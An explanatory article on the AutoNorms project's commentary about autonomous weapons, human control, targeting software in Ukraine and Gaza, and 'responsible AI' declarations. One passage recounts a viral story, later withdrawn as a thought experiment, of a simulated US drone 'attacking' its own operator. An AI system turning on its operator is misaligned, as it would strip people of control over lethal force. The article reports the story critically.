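# The AutoNorms project's blog posts, op-eds and media commentary on autonomous weapons

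## What is AutoNorms, and what does it tell the public about autonomous weapons?

AutoNorms is a research project on how weapons with autonomous functions change international norms on the use of force. The political scientist Ingvild Bode led it from August 2020 to July 2025 at the Center for War Studies of the University of Southern Denmark, in Odense. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's fund for basic research, provided 1,499,759 euros, as Ruigrok reports in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (2026), the council's own feature on the project. The project's researchers write more for the general public than for journals. Their report to the EU, published in the research database CORDIS as *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, lists 26 op-eds up to January 2025 and 18 journal articles.

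Bode introduced the project in 2020 in *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*, where she named four countries to study: China, Japan, Russia and the United States. These countries had put the most money into weaponised AI or had the most advanced AI and robotics industries, so she thought they were the most likely to influence others. Their positions also differed enough to make a good comparison. The United States spoke openly about wanting more autonomy in weapons, while Russian diplomats questioned whether autonomous weapons existed at all. China hinted at support for a ban but defined the weapons to be banned in an unusual way, and Japan preferred to wait and see. The team later added France and India.

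A few people write most of the project's public texts. Bode came to Denmark from the University of Kent and now directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark. Hendrik Huelss wrote the earliest op-ed with her, and later a book. Anna Nadibaidze, who took her doctorate at the University of Southern Denmark, writes about Russia, AI in military decision-making, and the images used to illustrate both subjects. Qiaochu Zhang works on China, according to her profile at the European University Institute. Tom Watts and Ishmael Bhila have co-written texts with Bode.

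### The basic terms

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force without further human intervention, so nobody approves the individual strike. An AI decision support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets or actions to people, who formally make the decision. Much of the project's commentary concerns how meaningful their approval is.

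In this debate, human control means people's ability to understand, judge and stop a use of force. Diplomats usually say "meaningful human control" but have never settled what "meaningful" requires. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain, and its rule of precaution requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

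States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts certain weapons and has 128 states parties. Its Group of Governmental Experts (the CCW expert group) has met since 2017, typically twice a year, according to Asia Times. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

### How a routine becomes a norm

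The argument also depends on the terms "practice" and "norm". A practice is a repeated way of doing things, such as how a military designs, tests or operates a weapon. A norm is a shared understanding of what is appropriate, whether or not it is written into law. A norm is not necessarily good. In her interview with Ruigrok, Bode gives the example of slavery, which was once a norm in the sense that people treated it as normal.

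Bode thinks military practice often establishes norms before governments negotiate them. Scholars of international relations tend to look for new norms in public diplomacy, where governments state their positions at the UN, bargain, and agree on a treaty or declaration that then guides what they do. In her account, a military first buys a weapon with some automated function for an ordinary reason, usually speed. It writes procedures for the weapon and trains crews to follow them. The crews repeat the procedures for years, mostly out of public view, until the division of labour between operator and machine no longer seems like a choice. When diplomats later take up the issue, they inherit an idea of what is normal that nobody has debated. Her historical example is the landmine, which armies used for decades before it became the subject of a convention.

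In air defence, for example, a computer system detects an incoming object, classifies it and presents it to the operator as a target to attack. The operator has to approve or reject the attack, sometimes within ten seconds, which Bode considers hardly enough time to verify anything independently. Operators in this position are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. They are formally in control but may have very little control in practice, and the armed forces that run such systems have got used to this.

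The project stresses how states in Geneva dealt with these existing systems. According to the team's report on CORDIS, some states ignored them, some said that air defence and similar systems fell outside the discussion because a human operator was present, and some held them up as best practice. None looked closely at the quality of the human control. The researchers conclude that a minimal norm of human control has emerged, under which a reduced human role in specific decisions to use force counts as "appropriate" and "normal".

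In her 2020 introduction, Bode wrote that UN member states were using more than 130 systems that can autonomously track targets, including air defence systems and loitering munitions (explosive drones that wait over an area and then dive on a target). The university and the EU repeat the figure on their project pages, but Bode gives neither a list nor a source. A system that can track a target cannot necessarily select and attack it, so the figure is not a count of autonomous weapons. It does support the narrower point that machines were already doing part of the work of targeting while diplomats talked about autonomous weapons as something still to come.

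How routine leads to acceptance is harder to document because most of the practices are secret. The team attends UN meetings as observers, talks to officials in closed sessions, and reads manufacturers' brochures and press releases. It also compares military systems with better-documented civilian products that use much the same technology. Bode told Ruigrok that cases of fratricide, in which air defences fired on their own side, prompted people to speak up and led to reports on how the systems operated. This research is respectable, but it reveals more about what crews do than about what governments have come to consider proper. In the abstract of her academic article *Practice-based and public-deliberative normativity*, Bode distinguishes between how practice can make something seem normal and how it can carry ideas about what ought to be. An air defence officer, for example, may find the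 ten-second decision entirely normal and still think it a terrible way to decide. The op-eds tend to treat these two effects as the same.

The landmine example also shows that long-established practice does not always determine whether states will keep accepting a weapon. Most of the world's states banned anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty despite decades of routine use.

Events support the theory at least on the slowness of diplomacy. The CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013. Its review conference closed on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status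 is undecided.

### The early op-eds

Bode and Huelss (2017) first made the argument to a general readership in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2017, almost three years before AutoNorms began. A group of robotics and AI experts had just published an open letter urging the CCW to protect humanity from autonomous weapons. Bode and Huelss shared the experts' worry but objected to the way the weapons were being imagined. They argued that people who picture sophisticated humanoid machines will conclude that the world can wait to see whether such machines appear, when it is the "stupid" autonomous weapons that need attention now.

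Bode and Huelss took their definition of autonomy from basic robotics, where an automated machine runs through a fixed sequence and an autonomous one acts on what its sensors detect. By that definition, a robotic vacuum cleaner is autonomous. Britain's Ministry of Defence had just adopted a much stricter definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No working weapon met that standard, so the British promise not to develop autonomous armed aircraft ruled out very little. This is a strong criticism of the ministry, but the robotics definition has the opposite problem. It covers guided missiles that few governments would consider banning, so a rule based on it would need some other test to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

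The same article explains why militaries would drift towards autonomy without any major decision to do so. Organisations have what Bode and Huelss call procedural norms, internal standards for doing a job well, such as speed, reliability, endurance and precision. Autonomous weapons score highly on all of these but badly on ethics and accountability. Bode and Huelss expected law and ethics to yield or adapt where they conflict with procedural norms. Their evidence was that drones had become the preferred instrument of US security policy for such procedural reasons. This shows a bureaucracy coming to favour a technology, but the article leaves open whether drones also changed what other states regard as lawful.

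The Next Web's *AI has already been weaponized* (2018) reprints the next piece, which Bode wrote while still at Kent for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. She had just watched more than 70 countries argue in Geneva, where the United States claimed that autonomous weapons could make IHL easier to follow by making attacks more precise. Bode replied that states were keeping their existing systems out of the debate by labelling them "semi-autonomous" or "legacy" technology. She also pointed to remotely piloted drones. A human pulls the trigger, but the proposed target may come from intelligence data processed by opaque algorithms, and the human is poorly placed to question it. This concern about software that advises humans, rather than weapons that act alone, became far more prominent in the project's work a few years later.

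In the 2018 article, Bode argued that machines cannot follow IHL partly because nobody could program the legal definition of a civilian into AI. That objection, as she worded it, is weaker now because developers train their systems on examples and seldom write such definitions out as rules. Her other objection, that operators cannot see how the machine reached its answer, still applies because it does not depend on how the machine is programmed. She ended by calling for new international law. She noted that most of the countries in favour of a ban were developing ones, with a history of intervention by richer powers and the most to fear from the technology.

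The third early piece, Bode's *Lethal weapon*, was published during the AutoNorms project, in its third month. The *Independent* ran it with a note that The Conversation had published it first. The newspaper's page has no date, but a list of articles under WordDisk's *War in Ukraine accelerates global drive toward killer robots* dates the original to 15 October 2020. The Madras Courier ran it the next day.

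By this time states had agreed in Geneva that nobody should delegate decisions to use force to machines "without any human control whatsoever". The United States, Britain and others favoured a "distributed" view, in which humans exercise control across the whole life of a weapon. Bode granted that this describes how modern militaries work, but objected that it lets a government concentrate human involvement in the early stages, where it matters less, and reduce it at the moment of attack. Most obligations under IHL concern that moment, such as judging whether a person is a combatant and whether a strike is proportionate. An engineer who tested the software two years earlier cannot make those judgements. Bode also argued that a machine that selects a person as a target violates human dignity by treating that person as an object, even if it makes no mistakes.

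### "Killer robots" in pictures and headlines

The project looks for norms in four settings: the military, international politics, civilian technology with military uses, and what Bode calls the popular imagination, meaning fiction, news coverage and the images that go with them. Nadibaidze (2024) discussed the last of these in *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, written for Better Images of AI, a non-profit that collects and commissions alternatives to the usual stock pictures of artificial intelligence.

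She looked through the images that editors and conference organisers use to illustrate "military AI". They included metallic humanoids with guns and red eyes, soldiers in virtual reality headsets against a soothing blue background, and many American drones, because photographs from the US Department of Defense are free to use. The MQ-9 Reaper, a frequent choice, is not an autonomous weapon system. A cut-out of a metallic robot even stood at the entrance to a conference in Vienna in April 2024, where diplomats met to discuss regulation.

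Nadibaidze objects to Terminator imagery because it places the problem in the future, although armed forces already use the technology. It also suggests that machines will replace soldiers, whereas most military plans involve people working with machines. It leaves out the people who chose to build and buy the systems, and it draws attention away from less dramatic software that analyses data and advises commanders. She would like images to show the people behind the systems, and the soldiers and civilians whom the systems may affect. She says the AutoNorms blog avoids the standard imagery and uses the Better Images library as much as possible. The project's report on CORDIS comes with a photograph of an etched computer chip.

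The post relies on examples. Nadibaidze does not count images or test how they affect viewers, so her claim that they shape perceptions is plausible but untested.

The team has had trouble keeping to this standard in its own op-eds. "Killer robots" appears in the headline of the 2018 article and in the headline of the 2020 article, both at The Conversation and in the *Independent*. The phrase attracts readers, but it also brings the Terminator to mind. The *Independent* added a line below the headline warning that weaponised AI "could soon be fighting our wars for us". Bode's article does discuss future machines that might kill without human intervention, but it also notes that some weapons already have autonomous capabilities. Editors commonly choose headlines, and Nadibaidze observes that researchers often get no say in the pictures either. But Bode also used the phrase, in quotation marks,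 in the body of the 2018 article, while complaining that the debate made the issue seem "more futuristic than it really is".

### Outlets, readers and public roles

Texts on the project's own site mostly reach people who already follow the subject, but some also appear elsewhere. Opinio Juris, a blog for international lawyers, carries a contribution by Nadibaidze on governments' talk of "responsible AI" and notes that it also appears on the AutoNorms website. The International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog is probably read by humanitarian staff and lawyers who advise armed forces. Bode's author page at the ICRC lists three posts: one with Watts on loitering munitions, one of her own on algorithmic bias, and one with Bhila on bias in decision support systems. The *Bulletin*, which is aimed at readers interested in arms control, published another piece by Watts and Bode (2021),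 whose title nearly states the project's thesis: *Worried about the autonomous weapons of the future? Look at what's already gone wrong*.

The project's commentary circulated most widely through The Conversation, whose licence lets other outlets reprint its articles for free, so one text by Bode could appear in both a London newspaper and an Indian one. Nadibaidze's commentary on Russia's claims about AI weapons, written for the Canadian network RAS-NSA in early 2023, also came out in French, as Le Rubicon's *La guerre low tech de la Russie contre l'Ukraine* (2023).

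Bode also addresses officials directly. She speaks at UN meetings, works with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and has submitted evidence to parliamentary and UN inquiries. Ruigrok writes that she served on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government set up in 2023 and which finished its work in September 2025. However, the commission's final report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), does not list her among the commissioners. She did write one of the commission's expert policy notes, on human control as an emerging norm, which is listed in HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications*. These roles give her access that few academics have, but they also make her a participant in the process she studies. She says openly that she wants it to lead to binding international law.

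Bode has concluded that if practices make norms, better practices should make better norms. A follow-on project, AutoPractices, ran from June 2024 to December 2025, according to the Center for War Studies, and set out to change how militaries design weapons and train people to use them. Her emphasis has shifted a little. In 2020 she warned that attention to the early stages of a weapon's life could undermine control at the moment of attack. In 2026 she told Ruigrok that designers often make the choices that determine human control, and that little can be changed once a system is in use. These positions are compatible if good design allows an operator to understand and refuse a target later on, but not if a ministry treats the design work as a substitute for the operator, which was her original fear.

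## What do its researchers conclude from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza?

AutoNorms researchers draw much the same conclusion from both wars, that people can stay formally in charge of an attack and still lose the ability to judge it. Their writing on Ukraine is mostly about loitering munitions, whose operators usually watch the weapon over a data link and approve the strike. Their writing on Gaza is about decision support systems, which suggest targets that people then attack with other weapons.

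### Loitering munitions

Bode and Watts made the argument about loitering munitions on the ICRC's law and policy blog in June 2023. A story had just gone viral about a simulated American drone that "attacked" its own operator, but its source in the US Air Force then explained that it was only a thought experiment. Bode and Watts thought the debate did not need such stories, because weapons that armed forces had already used in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine were enough to show the problem.

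Some early loitering munitions find and attack targets on their own. Israel's Harpy attacks radar systems without asking an operator, so experts widely regard it as an AWS. Most manufacturers say that their current weapons keep a "human in the loop", meaning that an operator follows the flight over a two-way link and must authorise the attack. Bode and Watts accept that loitering munitions do not currently appear to be used as AWS, but they worry about the precedent. The number of states making these weapons rose from fewer than 10 in 2017 to nearly 24 by mid-2022, and the war in Ukraine was increasing demand further.

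Bode and Watts are especially concerned about latent capability, an ability to attack without a human that a manufacturer has built into a weapon but says nobody uses. Their example is the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM. In 2021, a UN panel suggested that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in 2020, without any link to an operator, to attack militias. STM replied that an operator carries out every mission. Before the report came out, however, STM had advertised the weapon as having "both autonomous and manual modes". The chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade munition, had likewise said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". Bode and Watts expect that a military with such a capability may eventually use it to gain an advantage, since no specific treaty forbids it.

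They also object to how far the weapons have moved from their original purpose of destroying radars. Of 24 systems they examined, 14 can target people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. The anti-personnel types can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A munition with a 50-kilometre range could in principle strike anywhere in about 7,850 square kilometres, three times the area of Luxembourg, and the person who launches it does not yet know the exact target. An operator who approves the final dive does know the target, so this concern matters most when the link between operator and munition is poor or absent.

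The figures come from a longer study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, in which Bode and Watts catalogued public information on the 24 systems' technical details, development history and use of autonomy. They also studied three conflicts in detail: the Libyan civil war, the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh and the war in Ukraine. They concluded that operators may not always be able to verify a target visually before the attack. This conclusion has to be tentative because much of the public information comes from manufacturers, and it is better evidence of what they want to sell than of what crews do.

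Bode and Watts raise this problem themselves, citing STM's change of story as an example. In response, they ask states to publish more about the quality of human control in specific targeting decisions, including, where appropriate, how they train operators. Bode and Watts wrote the study in collaboration with Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Bode and Watts call for binding rules on autonomous weapons. States would have to keep real-time, direct human assessment of each target as a "firewall". They would also have to limit how long and over how large an area these weapons may operate, and keep loitering munitions that function as autonomous weapons out of populated areas. Autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, never people. The rules would also ban machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering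 munitions, because it could make individual decisions harder to predict and explain.

### The problem of jamming

An operator cannot assess a target in real time if the enemy has jammed the video link, and both sides in Ukraine jam constantly. Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko report in the Lieber Institute's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* (2025) that both armies have begun to steer drones through fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect, and are developing drones that need no outside signal. Bendett and Kirichenko cite estimates that adding AI to Ukraine's small camera-guided drones raised their strike rate from 30–50% to around 80%. Ukraine has a strong reason to want this improvement because it uses drones to make up for a shortage of artillery shells.

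But the estimate does not show that a drone must choose its own target. A Ukrainian pilot told Bendett and Kirichenko that the pilot must first identify the target, then let the drone home in on it if technical limits prevent manual control. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that until recently this was the only way either side had used machine vision on a large scale. Much of the military benefit may therefore be possible with humans selecting the targets. The ban on machine learning is harder to defend, because it would probably also cover software that only follows a tank after a pilot has selected it.

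Bode and Watts anticipate that militaries will be tempted by autonomous weapons, and treat this as a reason to have binding law. That explains why a rule is needed, but not why a country under invasion would obey it while its enemy ignores it. Bendett and Kirichenko, who stress this problem, think a comprehensive ban is improbable and would settle for limits that states impose on themselves.

### Two attacks without an operator

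On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been picking its own target. According to Meduza's account of that article, an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, where it looks for a type of object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

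The evidence is fairly good, though most of it comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside the wreckage of Molniya drones, the investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images used for navigation and code listing the kinds of target. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed it had made them. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

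Local reports from before the deaths also support this. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, described such drones over the city on 3 July. Ukraine says Russia had been testing them there since May.

This was close to what Bode and Watts had warned about three years earlier, and it would have broken most of their proposed rules. Nobody assessed the target in real time, the drone relied on a trained recognition system in a populated area, and a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature. Their limits on time and area would have made less difference, since the drone was flying a set course to one petrol station. A ban on targeting people would not have applied, because the drone was searching for propane tanks.

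It is less clear whether autonomy caused the deaths. A person chose to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, and a remotely piloted drone might have hit the same building. With a working video link, a pilot could at least have seen people running for shelter and turned away. But a human who can see the target offers little protection if he intends to kill civilians, and Bendett and Kirichenko write that Russian forces use drones to hunt civilians in Kherson. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, people decided to treat all fuel containers as targets before the drone took off. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, finds the legal fault in that decision, which he thinks likely amounts to a war crime even though the three civilians were not the target.

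Evidence for the other attack is much thinner. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones on Russian soldiers about two years earlier. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes ten drones that came down on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) likewise traces the story to a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry.

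The Asser Institute treats the attack as established. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar, is more careful and includes the qualifier "if confirmed". Caution is sensible because the Kargu-2 affair showed that a manufacturer's claims about autonomy can change with the audience, and a drone maker stands to gain from a reputation for lethal products. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, this attack fits the 2023 warning better than the Zaporizhzhia attack does, because the drones were hunting people and would strike anyone they found in the area.

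Bode and Watts were right about the trend. Ukraine is also testing drones in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. It is less certain that using such weapons has made the practice acceptable, as the project's theory about practices and norms would suggest. After the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line", which suggests that they do not consider the practice normal.

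The attacks also raise the question of who is responsible when there was no human control, which rules on human control do not settle. In an op-ed summarised by the Asser Institute, its researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that develop them. His proposal would complement that of Bode and Watts, and it does not depend on finding an operator who made a deliberate choice.

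### Targeting software in Gaza

The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025), an advocacy group, calls Israel's use of decision support systems in Gaza arguably the most extensively documented case of military AI so far, though the documentation is mostly journalism based on anonymous Israeli sources. The best-known system is Lavender, which reportedly produced a database of some 37,000 potential human targets, as Moffett recounts. Intelligence sources also said the military tolerated significant numbers of civilian deaths in a strike on one senior militant.

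The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement to the Guardian, which published the sources' claims in April 2024. The military said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one, and said its analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definitions. People approved the strikes in both accounts, but the accounts differ on how much those people checked.

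Bode's example of the ten-second decision helps explain why that matters, though she gave it to Ruigrok while discussing air defence, not how Israeli officers worked in Gaza. Suppose an air defence system labels an incoming aircraft as hostile. In ten seconds, a trained operator could read the label, look at the aircraft's speed, height and course, and perhaps notice that it was following a route reserved for friendly aircraft. All this information comes from the system that produced the label, so a mistake in its radar data would mislead the operator too. An independent check would require another sensor or a call to another unit, and the operator would barely have time to start one.

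Air defence crews have to hurry because a missile may be about to hit them. An army usually has more time to assess a house on a target list, so if it approves such targets in seconds, it has often chosen to be quick. The necessary checks are also different. Someone has to find out who lives in the house, who else is inside and how old the intelligence is, and the screen with the system's recommendation may show none of this. Extra time would not help much if the analyst had no other information, or trusted the software too much to look for any. Bode's worry that the supervisor lacks situational awareness therefore applies more directly to Gaza than the ten-second figure does.

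On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the US-Israeli operation in Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. According to Moffett, a US inquiry found that the school was still flagged as part of a neighbouring military compound, years after it had been separated from it. Officials blamed outdated data, not the technology. A UN fact-finding mission said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The case supports the concern about verification, but it also shows that outdated data can lead to deaths without any failure of AI.

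Marijan interviewed Nadibaidze for the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares in the summer of 2025. In the interview, *AI in decision support systems*, Nadibaidze said the role of decision support systems is hard to trace because they can influence a decision indirectly and at many steps. People officially have the last word, but they may have relied too heavily on the software, which makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable when something goes wrong. She saw faster decisions and too much trust in the output as general trends in recent wars, and doubted that they always brought a strategic benefit. She also warned against relying on battlefield information that researchers cannot fully verify, and against treating technology as an outside force that simply acts on people. She thought an assessment has to take account of the politics and institutions of each conflict.

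Her next text on the subject was much blunter. In *Demonstrating the Future of War* (November 2025), Vanderborght and Nadibaidze mainly criticise the promotional videos of American defence companies, but they use Gaza as a counter-example. They cite a statement by Alexander Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, that the Israeli military uses Palantir's software in its targeting. They argue that the "mass destruction and genocidal violence in Gaza" show that AI has given Israel more potent means of surveillance and killing instead of tools of precision. They add that the reported uses of decision support, especially in 2023 and 2024, illustrate a lack of humanity "in the loop" even though humans were present.

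Karp's statement is a reported fact, and the rest is Vanderborght and Nadibaidze's judgement. Israel rejects the accusation of genocide. The destruction in Gaza is good evidence against the promise that data-driven war is clean, but it does not show how much the software contributed. An army that accepts many civilian deaths per strike can destroy a city using target lists drawn up by hand. To support the stronger claim, Vanderborght and Nadibaidze would need to show that software produced targets faster than analysts could have, and that officers approved them with less scrutiny. The reports about Lavender suggest something like this, but the Israeli military denies it. The point needed more hedging by Nadibaidze's own standard from a few months earlier.

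### Bias in the data and in its users

Even an officer who takes the time to check may be working from a skewed list. In *Falling under the radar* (March 2024), Bode argued that bias in military AI is as much a social problem as a technical one. Her best evidence comes from civilian software. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify people as male or female from a picture of the face, and the worst misclassified dark-skinned women about a third of the time. Bode notes that systems of this kind had worked well in earlier tests. She expects military systems to have similar faults because they use the same techniques, often with less training data, and because data from one conflict may not suit another.

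Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, applied this to targeting software in September of that year. They do not mention Gaza or Israel. They follow bias through four stages:

- When developers assemble the data, they decide which traits mark a suspect. A system could start from the assumption that any devout Muslim is an extremist.
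- During design, people label the examples and bring their own prejudices to the task. The model may also perform badly on kinds of people or objects that appear rarely in its data.
- In use, automation bias lets a recommendation through that people might have questioned if a colleague had made it. The software may also learn from its own results. If it keeps flagging people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood and nobody corrects it, it may come to treat everyone there who looks like that as a threat.
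- After use, a review could catch these errors. Without one, the biased results become data for later decisions, and people may go on repeating the bias when they no longer use the software.

The stage of use bears most directly on the reports from Gaza. Bode and Bhila compare targeting software with online marketing, where a system keeps finding material related to whatever has already caught a user's attention. They think a military system might start with a modest number of suspects and keep adding people linked to them, since its purpose is to find more targets. If they are right, a long list does not show that the software has found many combatants. But this is reasoning by analogy, and Bode and Bhila do not measure bias in any military system. They say there is no transparency about the data sets, which makes measuring bias close to impossible for outsiders.

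Bode and Bhila slightly overstate their legal argument. They say that a bias can violate IHL's ban on adverse distinction, meaning worse treatment on grounds such as race, sex or religion, even if nobody intended it. But one of the two provisions they cite, Article 85(4)(c) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, covers only wilful acts. The customary rule they also cite is a better basis for their claim.

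A defender of the software could reply that human analysts have prejudices too, so the fair comparison is between analysts who use the software and analysts who don't. Neither post makes that comparison. Bode's answer is that software meant to improve on human judgement still depends heavily on it, because people choose the data, label it and act on the results. She therefore doubts that technical corrections will be enough and wants a wider range of people to design the systems. That might catch some bad assumptions early, but it would not help an officer in a hurry check the name on the screen.

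## Why do they object to governments' talk of "responsible AI"?

AutoNorms researchers think governments can promise "responsible AI" without agreeing on what it requires, and they fear that such promises will take the place of binding law. States that use this framing accept that armed forces will use AI and promise to use it well. The responsibility lies with the people who build, buy and use the systems, not with the software.

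### What governments have promised

Defence ministries used the language of "responsible AI" first. The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and Britain issued guidelines on the "Ambitious, Safe, and Responsible" use of AI in June 2022. The Netherlands and South Korea then convened the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed its Call to Action, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

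*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that 63 states adopted a Blueprint for Action at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. China, India and Israel attended but did not join, and Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. According to the law and policy forum Just Security, China objected mainly to wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

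The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew 85 states, but only 35 signed its outcome document at the time, according to a Reuters report in the newspaper Dawn. By July, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 endorsers, which did not include the United States or China.

The United States also used the Hague summit to announce its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The number of states endorsing it rose from 32 by 1 November 2023 (Steene and Jenks, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023) to 54 by March 2024 (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024) and close to 60 by October 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

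The version that states endorsed in November 2023 contains ten measures, some of them fairly concrete. Under these measures, senior officials should oversee the development of high-consequence systems. Armed forces should test systems throughout their working lives, train operators to resist automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

However, none of the ten measures requires a person to approve each target. The declaration is not legally binding, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a state keeps to it. Under the declaration, states should make their design methods and data auditable by their own defence personnel, but Steene and Jenks explain that this does not extend to anyone else. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the declaration.

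### The argument of March 2023

In *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain*, published in Opinio Juris shortly after the Hague summit, Nadibaidze argues that this framing makes binding rules harder to reach. Nobody has settled what Responsible AI means, so each state can define it for itself, meet its own definition, and present a voluntary national declaration as sufficient. Officials also describe their own armed forces as responsible and their rivals as irresponsible, which makes a common rule look like a contest with winners and losers.

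Her evidence is strongest on the vagueness of "responsible AI". She had watched the summit's participants agree that responsibility mattered but disagree about what it implied. Only a few states had published guidance on what they considered responsible, and she quotes the researchers Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis as saying that the concept "appears to be more or less an empty shell". But supporters of a treaty have a similar problem. In February 2023, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for binding rules to guarantee "meaningful human control", a phrase that diplomats have not managed to define either.

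Nadibaidze's evidence for the claim that vagueness leads states to prefer voluntary measures is the example of the American declaration and a survey of the audience at one of the summit's sessions. People who choose to attend a panel on algorithmic warfare are not a good sample of governments. The survey may show what was popular among them, but not whether the framing made it popular. A government that already disliked treaties would have preferred voluntary measures anyway.

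Nadibaidze says that many officials at the summit described only some states' military AI as responsible, but she names none of them. An American fact sheet on the declaration, which Steene and Jenks quote, comes close to this. It says that "responsible militaries" will use AI in ways that lower risk, which suggests that other militaries will not.

She mostly asserts that the framing holds back binding law, and she is careful to call this a risk. Her post contains some evidence against it. The CCW expert group had made little progress since 2019, well before the first REAIM summit in The Hague, and its meeting in March 2023 went better than usual. She names India, Israel, Russia and Türkiye as opposing a combination of bans and regulations, and the summit doesn't explain their opposition.

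Nadibaidze also describes binding rules as a "win-win situation for everyone". A government that believes it is ahead in military AI, or that its enemies would cheat, will not agree, and she does not try to persuade it. She has unexpected support from Petter Bedoire, chief technology officer of the Swedish arms company Saab, who told the summit that "IHL is not precise enough" and that governments should give more guidance on accountability.

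### Who decides when a machine advises?

A year later, in April 2024, Bode and Nadibaidze gave the "responsible AI" framing more credit in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. Their post starts from what they call distributed agency. They argue that in military decisions, people and machines increasingly share the ability to make choices and act, in ways that make their contributions hard to separate.

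An officer who approves a target suggested by software makes a choice, but programmers have already set the software's basic parameters, and workers have labelled the data that trained it. The software lets the officer get through far more information than before, but also limits which options the officer sees. Bode and Nadibaidze cite human factors research (the study of how people work with machines), which has found that people often understand such systems poorly and perform badly when they suddenly have to intervene.

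Bode and Nadibaidze welcome part of the Responsible AI framework. Diplomats in Geneva had spent a decade discussing weapons that act without human intervention, but most of the changes under way involve people working with software. REAIM covers decision support systems as well as weapons, considers the whole life of a system from research to retirement, and includes companies and researchers alongside governments.

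In 2020, though, Bode had complained that governments used a "distributed" view of human control to move people away from the moment of attack. Her account of distributed agency with Nadibaidze describes how decisions come about and does not excuse anyone, but a ministry could use it to argue that no single person was to blame. Lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) avoid this problem by holding one person responsible. "The commander remains accountable", its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Bode and Nadibaidze do not explain how distributed agency fits with that rule.

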